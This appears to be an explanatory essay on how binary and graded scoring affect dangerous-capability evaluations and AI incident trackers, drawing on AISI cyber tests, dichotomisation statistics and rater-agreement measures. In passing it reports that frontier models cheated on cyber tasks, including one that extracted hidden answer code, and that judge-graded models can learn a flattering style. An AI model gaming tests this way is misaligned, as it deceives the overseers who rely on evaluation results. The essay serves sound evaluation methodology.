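# Binary versus graded scoring in dangerous capability evaluations and AI incident trackers

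## How an observation becomes a score, and where yes or no can enter

People who test AI systems for dangerous abilities or record the harm AI systems do have to turn what they see into a score. A binary score has two values, such as pass and fail, or present and absent. A graded score has three or more ordered values and can be continuous. The same observations can look quite different depending on which the scorer picks.

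The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, uses a simulated cyberattack called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance of a company network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. On a pass/fail count, Mythos Preview therefore scored 3 and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0. The two models are closer when scored by average steps completed, with 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. If a finished run counts as 32 steps, Mythos Preview's seven failed runs must have averaged about 18, which is closer still to Opus 4.6's average.

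All of these numbers are correct. The pass result matters because an attacker who stalls at step 16 does not control the network, but a defender who wants some warning before the first pass needs to know how many steps were completed.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carry out a cyberattack. Early evaluations were yes-or-no tests almost by design. According to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), testers at the time defined an undesirable behaviour and then used various improvised techniques to see whether they could elicit it from the model. AI companies now use the results to decide on releases, improve safeguards and persuade outsiders that a model is safe enough, and governments use them to spot emerging risks (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability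 Evaluations*, 2026).

An incident tracker is a public record of events in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, harm. The AI Incident Database, for example, groups public reports into incidents, and the OECD runs a monitor that also covers hazards. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) present a narrower tracker with 487 records about AI agents, which act through tools and delegated authority. They built it largely for people who design security tests. They compared it with one existing suite of 1,054 test cases and found that every test case began with an attacker, while 92 of the registry's records were failures with no attacker.

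### From observation to decision

Tests and trackers share a chain of five links.

| Link | In a capability test | In an incident tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Raw observation | A log of what the model did | News reports, security advisories, court papers |
| Item score | Success or failure on one attempt, or steps completed | A label on one record, such as whether anyone suffered harm |
| Aggregate | A success rate or an average | A count, or the share of records with that label |
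| Reported category | "Solved", or a company's risk rating | A verdict such as "a growing problem" |
| Decision | Whether to release the model | Which failures to test for or regulate |

Someone can cut the result into yes or no at any of these links, and the effect depends on where.

Yes-or-no scoring usually first enters when a single item is graded. Inspect, AISI's software for running evaluations, has four built-in grades. AISI's *Custom Scorers* lists their values as 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partial one, and 0 for an incorrect answer or no answer. But Inspect's standard scorer that uses an LLM judge (a language model in place of a human rater) gives no partial credit unless the tester turns it on, according to AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, so by default a nearly right answer and a hopeless one can both score 0.

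Scoring each item as a success or failure does less damage than one might expect if there are many items, because the results can be combined into a graded measure. AISI uses success rates on dozens of short cyber tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes with a stated probability. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a probability of 80% and reports a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

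Averaging cannot correct for a doubtful rule about which attempts count as successes. The research non-profit METR (2026) started to measure a time horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. A tester can pass, fail or discard such an attempt, and over many attempts the choice changes the final figure.

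Cuts can also sit inside a number that looks graded. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) scores an agent's submission by a rule that comes down to this:

$$\text{Score} = 0.6\,m + 0.1\,k$$

Here $m$ is 1 if the agent's main figure is within 5 of the reference value and 0 otherwise, and $k$ is how many of four secondary figures are within 0.1 of their reference values. The score can take only ten values from 0 to 1. An agent loses 0.60 whether its main figure is off by 5.1 or by 50.

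At the aggregate, the trouble is often a label that vanishes. AISI's *Scoring Policy* notes that Inspect's default averaging over repeat runs converts "no answer" to 0 and erases the label. A model that refused to attack then looks the same as a model that tried and failed. For a judgement about danger that is a bad pair to merge, because refusals can be flimsy. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some cyber tasks, AISI got past the refusals with a small number of repeat attempts, as it reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

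Reducing a result to yes or no at the reported category loses more detail, because it hides all the finer measurements beneath that category. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for Zero Energy, a harder simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke in, but two newer OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in all the runs they completed with their cyber safeguards switched off. Both Astra models are therefore reported as having "solved" it, and both are rated "Critical" for cyber capability. OpenAI defines that level partly by a model's ability to develop working exploits against many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, and AISI said its results support the rating. But GPT-6.2 Astra was much faster and cheaper. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew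 through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a median solve of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Anyone asking how many attackers could afford such an attack would want those figures, which the category leaves out.

The final decision is often yes or no, because a company either releases a model or holds it back, but earlier stages can be graded. The company can keep the steps, costs and success rates until the decision and apply a single cut-off then. If the cut-off later looks wrong, the company can apply a new one to the same data, which would be impossible if it had recorded only "fail".

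Trackers also have to decide whether to include an event before any scoring starts. Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates to reach their 487 records. They then gave each record a yes-or-no label for whether a real party suffered a real consequence. The answer was yes for 184 records, or 38%. That share is weak evidence of how dangerous agents are, because it varies widely with the type of record. Real harm occurred in 92 of 110 records of attacks and attempts observed in the wild, but in only 2 of 199 records of vulnerabilities that came to light through responsible disclosure. Kumar and colleagues therefore treat the 38% as a product of what the registry contains.

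### Four kinds of scale

A score's scale determines which calculations with it are meaningful. The standard classification of scales comes from the psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*. He defined measurement as assigning numerals to things according to rules, and grouped scales by which changes to the numerals preserve the information they carry. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) gives the principle behind his advice on choosing statistics, which is to use only those that stay the same when one legitimate numbering replaces another.

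On a nominal scale, numbers only name categories. Kumar and colleagues, for example, sort their records by causal role: the agent acted, the AI was the target, a human acted on the AI's output, or a tester merely elicited something. Analysts can count the records in each class, identify the largest class, and test whether two such labels are associated, but they can't meaningfully average the causal roles.

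An ordinal scale puts categories in order but doesn't specify the distances between them. AISI, for example, grades its short cyber tasks as technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner or expert. Medians and percentiles are safe to use on this scale, but means are not, because nobody has established that the distance from apprentice to practitioner equals the distance from practitioner to expert. Numbering the levels 1, 2, 5 and 20 would preserve their order just as well as 1, 2, 3 and 4, but would produce different means.

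On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Calendar dates are one of Stevens's examples, and AISI uses them to measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as Opus 4.6, from February, so it was four months behind. It makes sense to subtract or average dates, but not to call one date 10% later than another.

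A ratio scale also has a true zero, so its values can be multiplied and divided. Time horizons are on a ratio scale, which is why AISI could meaningfully estimate in February 2026 that the cyber time horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months. But time horizons measure human working time, so doubling one doesn't show that a model is twice as able, let alone twice as dangerous. The count of steps completed in The Last Ones has the same limitation. Sixteen steps is exactly half of the total of 32, but some steps are surely harder than others, so the count is at best an ordinal measure of attacking ability.

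A binary score is a nominal scale with two classes. One advantage is that averaging zeros and ones is only counting, so a result like "3 of 10" requires no assumption about the spacing between grades. With partial credit, the average depends on that spacing. Suppose one model earns two partial grades while another earns one success and one failure. If a partial grade counts as 0.5, they tie. At 0.4 the second model leads, and at 0.6 the first does, although all three values keep the grades in the same order.

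Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the rule against averaging ordinal scores. Stevens himself conceded that such averages often lead to fruitful results and saw little point in outlawing them, but he warned that they are wrong to the extent that the intervals between scores are unequal. In 1993 the statisticians Velleman and Wilkinson went further in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, objecting that people who use the typology ignore both its early critics and decades of development in data analysis. A modest version of the rule seems enough for AI scores. If a ranking of models flips when someone renumbers the grades, the ranking depends on the numbers chosen.

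### False alarms and misses

A yes-or-no result can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is a yes when the true answer is no, as when an evaluator reports a dangerous ability that the model lacks, or a tracker counts harm that AI did not cause. A miss is a no when the true answer is yes. Charnock and colleagues use the statistical terms, false positive and false negative. A graded score can be too high or too low by some amount, but it produces false alarms or misses only after someone applies a cutoff that turns it into a yes or no.

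A stricter cut-off gives fewer false alarms but more misses. For example, the April version of Mythos Preview would pass if AISI required a model to finish The Last Ones only once, but would fail if AISI required it to finish in most of its attempts.

In capability tests, a pass is normally better evidence than a fail. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that success at a task establishes that a model has the ability, while failure may only mean that the testers did not find the way to bring it out. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflow flaws (a common memory bug) in one benchmark. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

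However, the argument holds only if the success is genuine, and more recent testing has made that less certain. AISI found that all five frontier models it examined cheated on cyber tasks, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. A scorer that checks only the final answer would pass many of these runs.

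### The number of levels and the need for judgement

The number of levels in a score doesn't determine whether its criteria can be observed or need judgement, so a yes-or-no score isn't necessarily more objective than a graded one. All combinations occur. For example, whether an answer matches a stored string is binary and observable, while the number of attack steps completed is graded and observable. A severity rating of minor, moderate or severe is also graded, but it usually needs judgement.

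The remaining combination, a yes or no that rests on judgement, is the easiest to mistake for a hard fact. Kumar and colleagues had to decide for each record whether the agent itself had acted, and they flagged the agent's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records. With their final labels, 33% of the cases in which an agent acted involved real harm. Relabelling the debatable records to make that share as low or as high as possible gives a range of 27% to 42%, so judgement alone can move the result by 15 points even though the calculation uses only yes-or-no labels.

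The choice between binary and graded scoring depends on information loss, reliability, bias and threshold gaming. Information loss occurs when different cases get the same score because they fall on the same side of a cut-off. Reliability is how consistently independent raters score the same case, which researchers often express as kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance. Bias is error that leans in one direction, so adding more raters who share it does not cancel it out. Threshold gaming is changing behaviour, testing or classification to land on the wanted side of a cut-off without changing what the score is meant to measure.

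## How much information a cut-off destroys

In statistics, dichotomisation means splitting graded scores into two groups. The information lost is easiest to calculate when scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and *The Cost of Dichotomization* (Cohen, 1983) gives the standard figures for that case.

Suppose a tester scores many AI models on a cyber test, and the score $X$ has correlation $r$ with a second measurement $Y$, such as how much each model helps real attackers. The tester rescales both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then replaces $X$ with $B$, which is 1 for models above the average and 0 for the rest.

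A correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. The covariance of $B$ and $Y$ is $r$ times the height of the bell curve at the cut-off, which is 0.399 at the centre. The standard deviation of $B$ is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.5$. So

$$\text{corr}(B, Y) = r \times \frac{0.399}{0.5} = r\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80\,r$$

Cutting a graded score at the mean reduces its correlation with another variable to about 80% of its original value. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so it falls to 64% of its original value. In one of Cohen's examples, a researcher with 80 cases and a true correlation of 0.30 has a 78% chance of detecting it. After a cut at the mean, the chance falls to 57%, the same as if the researcher had kept the graded scores but discarded 30 of the 80 cases.

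Cohen assumed that cutting $Y$ as well would multiply the correlation by 0.80 a second time. *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables* (MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues, 2002) pointed out that the correlation after cutting both variables at the mean is actually $(2/\pi)\arcsin r$. The mistake hardly matters for weak correlations, but a correlation of 0.90 falls to 0.71 instead of the 0.57 that Cohen's assumption gives.

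### Cut-offs far from the average

A capability tester often has a simpler question, which is how good one model is. Suppose its scores over repeated runs are normal with an unknown mean and a known standard deviation, and the tester records only whether each run passed a cut-off $c$ standard deviations from the mean. Write $\varphi(c)$ for the height of the bell curve at the cut-off and $\Phi(c)$ for the share of the curve below it. A small change in the mean moves the pass rate by $\varphi(c)$ times that change, while chance gives each pass/fail result a variance of $\Phi(c)[1-\Phi(c)]$. The information in a pass/fail result, as a fraction of the information in the graded score, is therefore

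$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\varphi(c)^2}{\Phi(c)\,[1-\Phi(c)]}$$

This equals the square of Cohen's multiplier for a cut at $c$, so both problems have the same answer. For a cut at the median, it is $0.399^2/0.25 = 0.64$. For a cut two standard deviations from the median, it is $0.054^2/(0.977 \times 0.023) = 0.13$.

| Cut-off's distance above the mean | Runs that pass | Information kept | Pass/fail runs needed to match one graded run |
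|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 64% | 1.6 |
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 44% | 2.3 |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 13% | 7.6 |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 1.5% | 69 |

This is a problem for tests of rare, extreme abilities, where the pass mark usually starts far above the model's average score. A model that averages two standard deviations below the mark will fail all of its first ten runs 79% of the time, and one that averages three below will do so 99% of the time, so a result of 0 out of 10 barely distinguishes them. The average of ten graded scores would typically fall within about a third of a standard deviation of each model's true average.

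More pass/fail runs can make up for the lost information. When the cut-off is two standard deviations from the mean, it takes about 76 pass/fail runs to get as much information as ten graded runs. At $168 a run, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's solves of Zero Energy, the pass/fail runs would cost nearly $12,800 and the graded runs $1,680.

A tester who can move the cut-off loses much less information. *Mean Estimation from Adaptive One-bit Measurements* (Kipnis and Duchi, 2017) studies an estimator that gets one yes-or-no answer per observation but can choose each question based on earlier answers. With many observations, it needs $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times as many as an estimator that sees the full scores. This ratio is the same as for a cut-off at the median, because the adaptive cut-offs approach the unknown mean. For a capability test, this suggests choosing tasks that the model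 passes about half the time and using the dangerous task, which is far from that level, to check the estimate.

Real scores aren't exactly normal, and Cohen thought the multipliers might be up to 15% higher in real data, which still leaves a substantial loss. They can also be lower. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei (2006), in *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression*, cite an efficiency of 48% at the median for an exponential distribution, which has a long tail on one side. Still, the pattern of greater loss further from the mean seems to hold. *Understanding the effects of dichotomization of continuous outcomes on geostatistical inference* (2020), which simulated maps of disease prevalence, found that the threshold's distance from the mean was one of the strongest influences on the loss of accuracy.

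Researchers tend not to collect enough extra data to make up for the information a cut-off destroys. Erik (2026), in *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information*, describes a study with the statisticians Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell of 21,435 clinical trials, two-thirds of which had a binary outcome. Those trials were larger on average than the others but had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The comparison is only suggestive, because some outcomes, such as death, are binary to begin with, so recording them that way discards no information.

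A commenter on Erik's post raised a good objection to treating the average as the thing to estimate. Two groups with the same mean but different spreads will have different pass rates. If two models both average two points below a pass mark, and one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 2, they pass 2.3% and 16% of the time. Erik replied that whether this difference is an artefact is partly a matter of opinion. For a cyberattack it is surely real, since an attacker who can retry needs only one success. The average would not show the difference, but the full set of graded scores would show both it and the pass rate.

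### Neighbours treated as opposites, and patterns that aren't there

Suppose four attack runs reach steps 2, 15, 17 and 31, and the tester sets the cut-off at step 16. The run that reached step 15 then gets the same score as the run that reached step 2, and the opposite score from the run that reached step 17. MacCallum and colleagues make this point with four people on a personality scale. Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei add that a model with a cut-off is unrealistic because outcomes normally change smoothly as a measurement rises.

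A cut-off also loses information about cases far past the line. Another of Erik's readers gave the example of lipase, an enzyme that doctors measure to diagnose acute pancreatitis. A result above 300 units counts as positive, and textbooks attach one strength of evidence to all positives, even though a result of 301 provides almost no evidence about whether the patient has the disease and a result of 3,000 provides strong evidence.

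Splitting two or more variables at a cut-off can create false effects as well as hide real ones. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 100 cases in which an outcome correlated 0.70 with one variable and 0.35 with another, and the two variables correlated 0.50 with each other. In an analysis of the full scores, the second variable had zero effect, because its link with the outcome came entirely through the first. After they split both variables at the median, the second had a statistically significant effect (p = .02).

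The false effect appears because the split only partly controls for the first variable. Cases in the "high" half still differ on that variable, and those that are also high on the second variable tend to be the highest on the first, so they have higher outcomes. In the same way, an analyst who split AI models into good and bad coders, and into more and less knowledgeable ones, could conclude that general knowledge helps a model hack when only coding skill does. More data would not remove the error, because it is a bias.

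Even with one cut variable, small samples can mislead. MacCallum and colleagues drew 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.30, and in 2,430 of them the correlation went *up* after a median split. A researcher who saw this might think the cut had removed noise. It had done the reverse: in a separate simulation, a measure with a reliability of 0.80 fell to between 0.50 and 0.60 after a split, depending on how they defined the true score. (Errors by human raters are a separate matter from this arithmetic.)

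The worst practice is to try many cut-offs and keep the one with the most impressive result. According to Royston, Altman and Sauerbrei, this raises the false-alarm rate from the nominal 5% to between 25% and 50%. They also show that such a cut-off is unstable. In data on 207 patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, the "optimal" age at which to divide the patients was 45 when they looked at age alone and 65 when they adjusted for other factors. With the cut-off at 65, the older group appeared to have 4.2 times the younger group's risk of death. When they chose each cut-off on one half of the data and applied it to the other half, the median estimate over 50 repeats was only 1.8 times the risk.

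### Why one cut-off leaves the scale unknown

The efficiency formula assumes the standard deviation is known. If it is unknown, a pass rate is not enough to determine the mean score. For example, a model whose scores average 2 points below the cut-off with a standard deviation of 1 passes 2.3% of the time, and so does a model whose scores average 4 points below with a standard deviation of 2.

Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, examines what follows when an LLM judge's yes-or-no verdicts serve as the reward in training. The judge checks each answer against several criteria, and training pushes the model towards answers that meet more of them. Cole treats each verdict as a score on a scale that the judge never reports:

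$$S_{ij} = \lambda_j\theta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad Y_{ij} = 1 \text{ if } S_{ij} > \tau_j, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the overall quality of answer $i$ as the judge sees it, $\lambda_j$ is how strongly criterion $j$ responds to that quality, $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise and $\tau_j$ is the cut-off. Multiplying every score's distance from its cut-off by 1.5 changes no verdict, because each score stays on the same side of its cut-off. Each yes-or-no criterion can be stretched by a different factor in this way, and the factor can't be recovered even from the complete table of verdicts, including how often the criteria agree. Cole proves that if the scores are normally distributed, these stretches are the only changes to their distribution that leave the distribution of verdicts the same.

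A second fixed cut-off removes the ambiguity. Add a "partly met" grade that begins one point below the pass mark, and the first of the two models above reaches it in 16% of runs but the second in only 6.7%. In general, convert the share of scores below each cut-off into a number of standard deviations from the mean, $z_1$ and $z_2$. Then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

and once the standard deviation $\sigma$ is known, either cut-off gives the mean. A fourth or fifth grade adds nothing to this particular repair, although it can expose other changes.

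Cole tested this on a small Qwen model in training on mathematics problems (the MATH dataset) and university science problems (SciBench). A larger Qwen model judged each answer on seven criteria as met, partly met or not met, and Cole merged the lower two grades to get a pass/fail version. The judge gave the middle grade about 17% of the time. Cole then stretched the fitted scores for one criterion at a time, for 14 stretches in all across the two datasets. Every stretch changed the three-grade results but left the pass/fail results unchanged. At a stretch of 1.5 and with 1,024 answers, a test on the three-grade results with a 5% false-alarm rate would have detected each stretch at least 96.5% of the time.

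These results are weaker evidence about practice than they look. The pass/fail result follows from the algebra, so it could hardly have been different. The detection rate is for a test given the exact distributions before and after the stretch, which a real monitor would have to estimate. Cole also searched for naturally occurring changes that were both harmful and exactly invisible, and found none. The repair works only if both cut-offs stay fixed, but the judge's cut-offs drifted on both datasets by more than sampling noise could explain.

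Part of Cole's model failed on a third dataset, HealthBench, which covers health questions. The model treats ordinary improvement as a change in one shared quality, $\theta$, that moves all the criteria together. On HealthBench, this predicted the judge's grades less accurately than assuming that nothing had changed, perhaps because the clinical tasks varied so much that each criterion moved separately. The proof about stretches still holds because it doesn't need a shared quality, but a monitor that relied on one to tell normal progress from cheating would have no sound baseline on HealthBench.

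Even a finer scale cannot distinguish a model whose answers have improved from one that has learned a confident or flattering style, if that style raises every criterion in proportion to $\lambda_j$. Cole constructed two such cases with identical full tables of grades, although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 percentage points. Their continuous scores would also have matched. Only outside evidence can separate the two, and in a test of hacking ability, getting it could be as simple as running the exploit.

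### When little is lost

All the information losses described so far come from ignoring differences within the two groups. If there are hardly any such differences, a cut-off between the groups loses little information.

An examination on the Linux command line comes close to this. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) reports the marks three instructors gave to 1,200 answers by second-year students, with partial credit available. A command mostly either works or doesn't, and when the researchers sorted the marks into ten bands, 334 answers fell in the lowest and 521 in the highest. The only other sizeable group was 133 answers at around half marks. If the remaining answers are spread evenly over the other bands, a pass mark at half keeps roughly 80% of the variance in the marks, compared with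 64% when normally distributed scores are cut at the median.

Testers should check that their data contain clumps before relying on them. MacCallum and colleagues accept a cut where statistical analysis supports two distinct types and a clear point between them, or where many cases pile up at one extreme, as when most people in a survey say they smoke zero cigarettes a day. They consider both situations rare in psychology. In *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, Streiner (2002) also allows a cut when the relation between two variables is nonlinear. Cohen, like MacCallum and colleagues, would fit a curve instead. That seems right when there is enough data to draw one, since a cut hides the shape of the relation. For data with many zeros, Erik suggests analysing the share of zeros and the amounts among the rest separately. A cyber tester could likewise report how many runs never got started and how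 far the others went.

A large enough effect will also remain detectable after a cut-off is applied. In a survey for *Accuracy Standards for AI at Work vs. Personal Life* (2026), people rated how much accuracy they needed from AI tools on a five-point scale, averaging 3.86 for work and 3.08 for personal life. Either a binary or a graded analysis could easily detect that difference of about 0.8 standard deviations. Similarly, a binary score would usually be enough to distinguish a model that completes every attack from one that completes none.

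Altman and Royston (2006) note in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* that the loss of information can be quite small with four or five groups instead of two. For a normal score divided into groups of equal size, the information kept about the mean rises from 64% with two groups to 79% with three, 86% with four and 90% with five, so adding a third group helps most.

The other way to recover differences of degree is to combine many yes-or-no results, as AISI does to estimate time horizons. In the Linux examination, most marks on the 16 exercises were near zero or near full, but the students' totals spread out. On average, the instructors failed 42.5% of students and gave 26.4% a pass, 25.3% a merit and 5.3% a distinction.

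How well this works depends on how difficult the tasks are. If their errors are independent, their information adds up. By the efficiency formula, sixteen tasks pitched at a model's level give about as much information as ten graded scores, but sixteen pitched two standard deviations above it give about as much as two. A test meant for models of very different ability therefore needs tasks of widely varying difficulty. These tasks act as many cut-offs on a single scale, so their total can provide information that one cut-off can't. The seven criteria in Cole's experiment don't combine in this way, because each has its own scale with a single cut-off.

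Independence is the harder condition to meet. In a chained attack such as The Last Ones, a model that gets stuck at an early step may never attempt the later ones, so the 32 steps provide far less information than 32 separate tasks would.

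## Whether raters agree more on yes or no than on degrees

The calculations so far treat every score as free of rater error. In practice raters disagree, and people who favour yes-or-no scoring often argue that better agreement makes up for the lost detail. Whether raters do agree more depends partly on how one measures agreement, and the most obvious measure is misleading.

### Agreement beyond chance

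Suppose two raters read the same 100 transcripts of a model talking to a would-be attacker and mark whether the model gave real help. Percentage agreement is the share of transcripts on which they give the same answer. Here are two possible results:

| | Help is rare | Help is common |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 2 | 46 |
| Both say no | 90 | 46 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 4 | 4 |
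| Percentage agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

The raters agree on 92 transcripts in both cases. But when help is rare, each of them says yes only six times, so they would agree on most transcripts even if they answered at random. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who later worked out the cost of dichotomisation, proposed kappa to correct for this:

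$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater gave the same number of yeses but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the rare case, $p_e = 0.06^2 + 0.94^2 = 0.887$, so kappa is $(0.92 - 0.887)/(1 - 0.887) = 0.29$. In the common case, $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is 0.84.

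Percentage agreement looks good in the rare case because the 90 easy negatives far outnumber the few transcripts that matter. At least one rater saw real help in ten transcripts, but both saw it in only two. A third rater who wrote "no" on every transcript without reading any would agree with each of the others 94% of the time, more than they agree with each other, but would get a kappa of 0. Some kinds of AI incident are even rarer. Someone who answered "no real harm" for every disclosed vulnerability in Kumar and colleagues' registry, without opening a record, would be right 99% of the time.

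Kappa can be low just because raters are looking for something rare, which some people consider unfair to the raters. Suppose each rater has a 96% chance of labeling any transcript correctly, and the raters make mistakes independently. Their kappa will be about 0.85 if half the transcripts contain real help, but about 0.30 if only 2% do. Their "yes" labels are also less reliable in the second case, because only a third of the transcripts that a rater marks "yes" contain real help. So a low kappa is a good reason not to trust raters' positives, even though it doesn't prove that the raters are bad.

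Kappa is also unstable when positives are scarce. If both raters had said yes to one of the eight disputed transcripts in the rare case, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.42. The same change in the common case would have raised it from 0.84 to 0.86. Publishing the four counts takes no extra work and lets readers see this sensitivity. Testers can also add more positive cases to the sample. This gives a steadier estimate, but the resulting kappa won't apply to real use, where positives are rare.

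### The same ratings at two cut-offs

Ordinary kappa counts every disagreement equally, so "minor" against "severe" is no worse than "minor" against "moderate". That is too crude for a graded scale. Weighted kappa charges more for larger disagreements:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of cases that the first rater put at level $i$ and the second at level $j$, and $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. With these quadratic weights, a disagreement of two levels counts four times as much as a disagreement of one. The weights treat the levels as equally spaced. With only two levels, weighted kappa is the same as ordinary kappa.

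Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement. It is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the average expected if all the ratings were shuffled together. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the analyst can choose a measure of disagreement that suits a nominal, ordinal or interval scale. For two raters and many cases, alpha is close to kappa, and in the rare case above it is also 0.29.

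To see how a cut-off affects agreement, suppose two raters again grade 100 transcripts, using a five-level scale for how much help a model gave. In the table, the rows are the first rater's levels and the columns are the second's.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 2 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 2 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 8 | 10 | 3 |
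| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |

They never differ by more than one level, and over half of their disagreements are between levels 3 and 4. An analyst could summarise these ratings in several ways:

| Scoring | Percentage agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Five levels, exact matches only | 70% | 0.61 |
| Five levels, quadratic weights | not applicable | 0.93 |
| Yes means level 3 or above | 96% | 0.92 |
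| Yes means level 4 or above | 84% | 0.64 |

Moving the cut-off by one level lowers kappa from 0.92 to 0.64. Many transcripts sit near the border between levels 3 and 4, and a cut-off there turns 16 small disagreements into 16 complete ones. Someone could therefore make yes-or-no scoring look more reliable by comparing 0.92 with 0.61, or less reliable by comparing 0.64 with 0.93.

Percentage agreement can't settle the question either, because merging levels never lowers it. Any two ratings that matched before the merger still match afterwards. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which compares ways of rating AI answers to clinical questions, reduces a five-point scale to three points on the grounds that the "partially agree" options added variability but no value. That may well be right, but a rise in percentage agreement after such a merger would not be evidence for it.

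Merging levels afterwards is also different from asking raters a yes-or-no question. Raters with only two options must each decide where the line is, and they may put it in different places.

### Experiments with human raters

The psychologists Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate a shop or restaurant they had recently visited. Each person rated the same five features, such as promptness of service, on eleven scales, one for each number of points from 2 to 11 and one with 101. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the ratings. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.88 for the two-point scale and 0.86 for the three-point scale. It rose to 0.93 with seven points and 0.94 with eight or nine, then fell to 0.90 with 101. The correlation for the two-point scale was significantly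 lower than for every scale with six to ten points.

This is evidence against yes-or-no scales, but it doesn't directly address whether raters agree with each other. The experiment measured whether people were consistent with themselves, and since they chose which shop or restaurant to rate, it couldn't measure whether two people would give the same place the same score. A correlation also falls when a scale records less information, even if people rate just as carefully. The differences were modest, and those in internal consistency (how strongly the five answers on a scale correlate with one another) weren't statistically significant.

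Earlier studies of agreement between raters, which Preston and Colman review, had mixed results, but none of the three described here found that raters agree most on a two-point scale. In the 1950s, Bendig found that agreement was about the same on scales of three to nine points and lower at eleven. In a 1985 simulation by Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer, agreement rose from two points to seven and then levelled off. Matell and Jacoby concluded in 1971 that two points might be enough, because the number of points made no difference to reliability or validity.

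Medical examiners have had a similar argument for decades. Some mark trainees on a checklist of specific steps, usually as done or not done, while others give global ratings, which are graded judgements of broad qualities such as skill with instruments. In a 1996 examination, 53 surgical residents performed operations on bench models at eight 15-minute stations. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while a second surgeon gave only a global rating. This design can show whether filling in a checklist changes the rating that follows, but not whether two surgeons would fill in the checklist the same way, because only one of them had it.

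A 2015 systematic review of 45 studies that used both methods in simulated medical tasks has figures on that point:

| Type of reliability | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items on the form | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Checklists were slightly more reliable between raters, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Global ratings were more reliable between items and between stations, though the figures for items come from only a handful of studies. Reliability between stations is perhaps the most useful of the three measures for assessing a general skill, because it shows whether a trainee who does well on one task also does well on others. High reliability between items is harder to interpret. It could mean that the items measure one real skill, or that an examiner who likes a trainee marks everything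 up. Checklists also have a practical drawback, according to the review, because each task needs its own.

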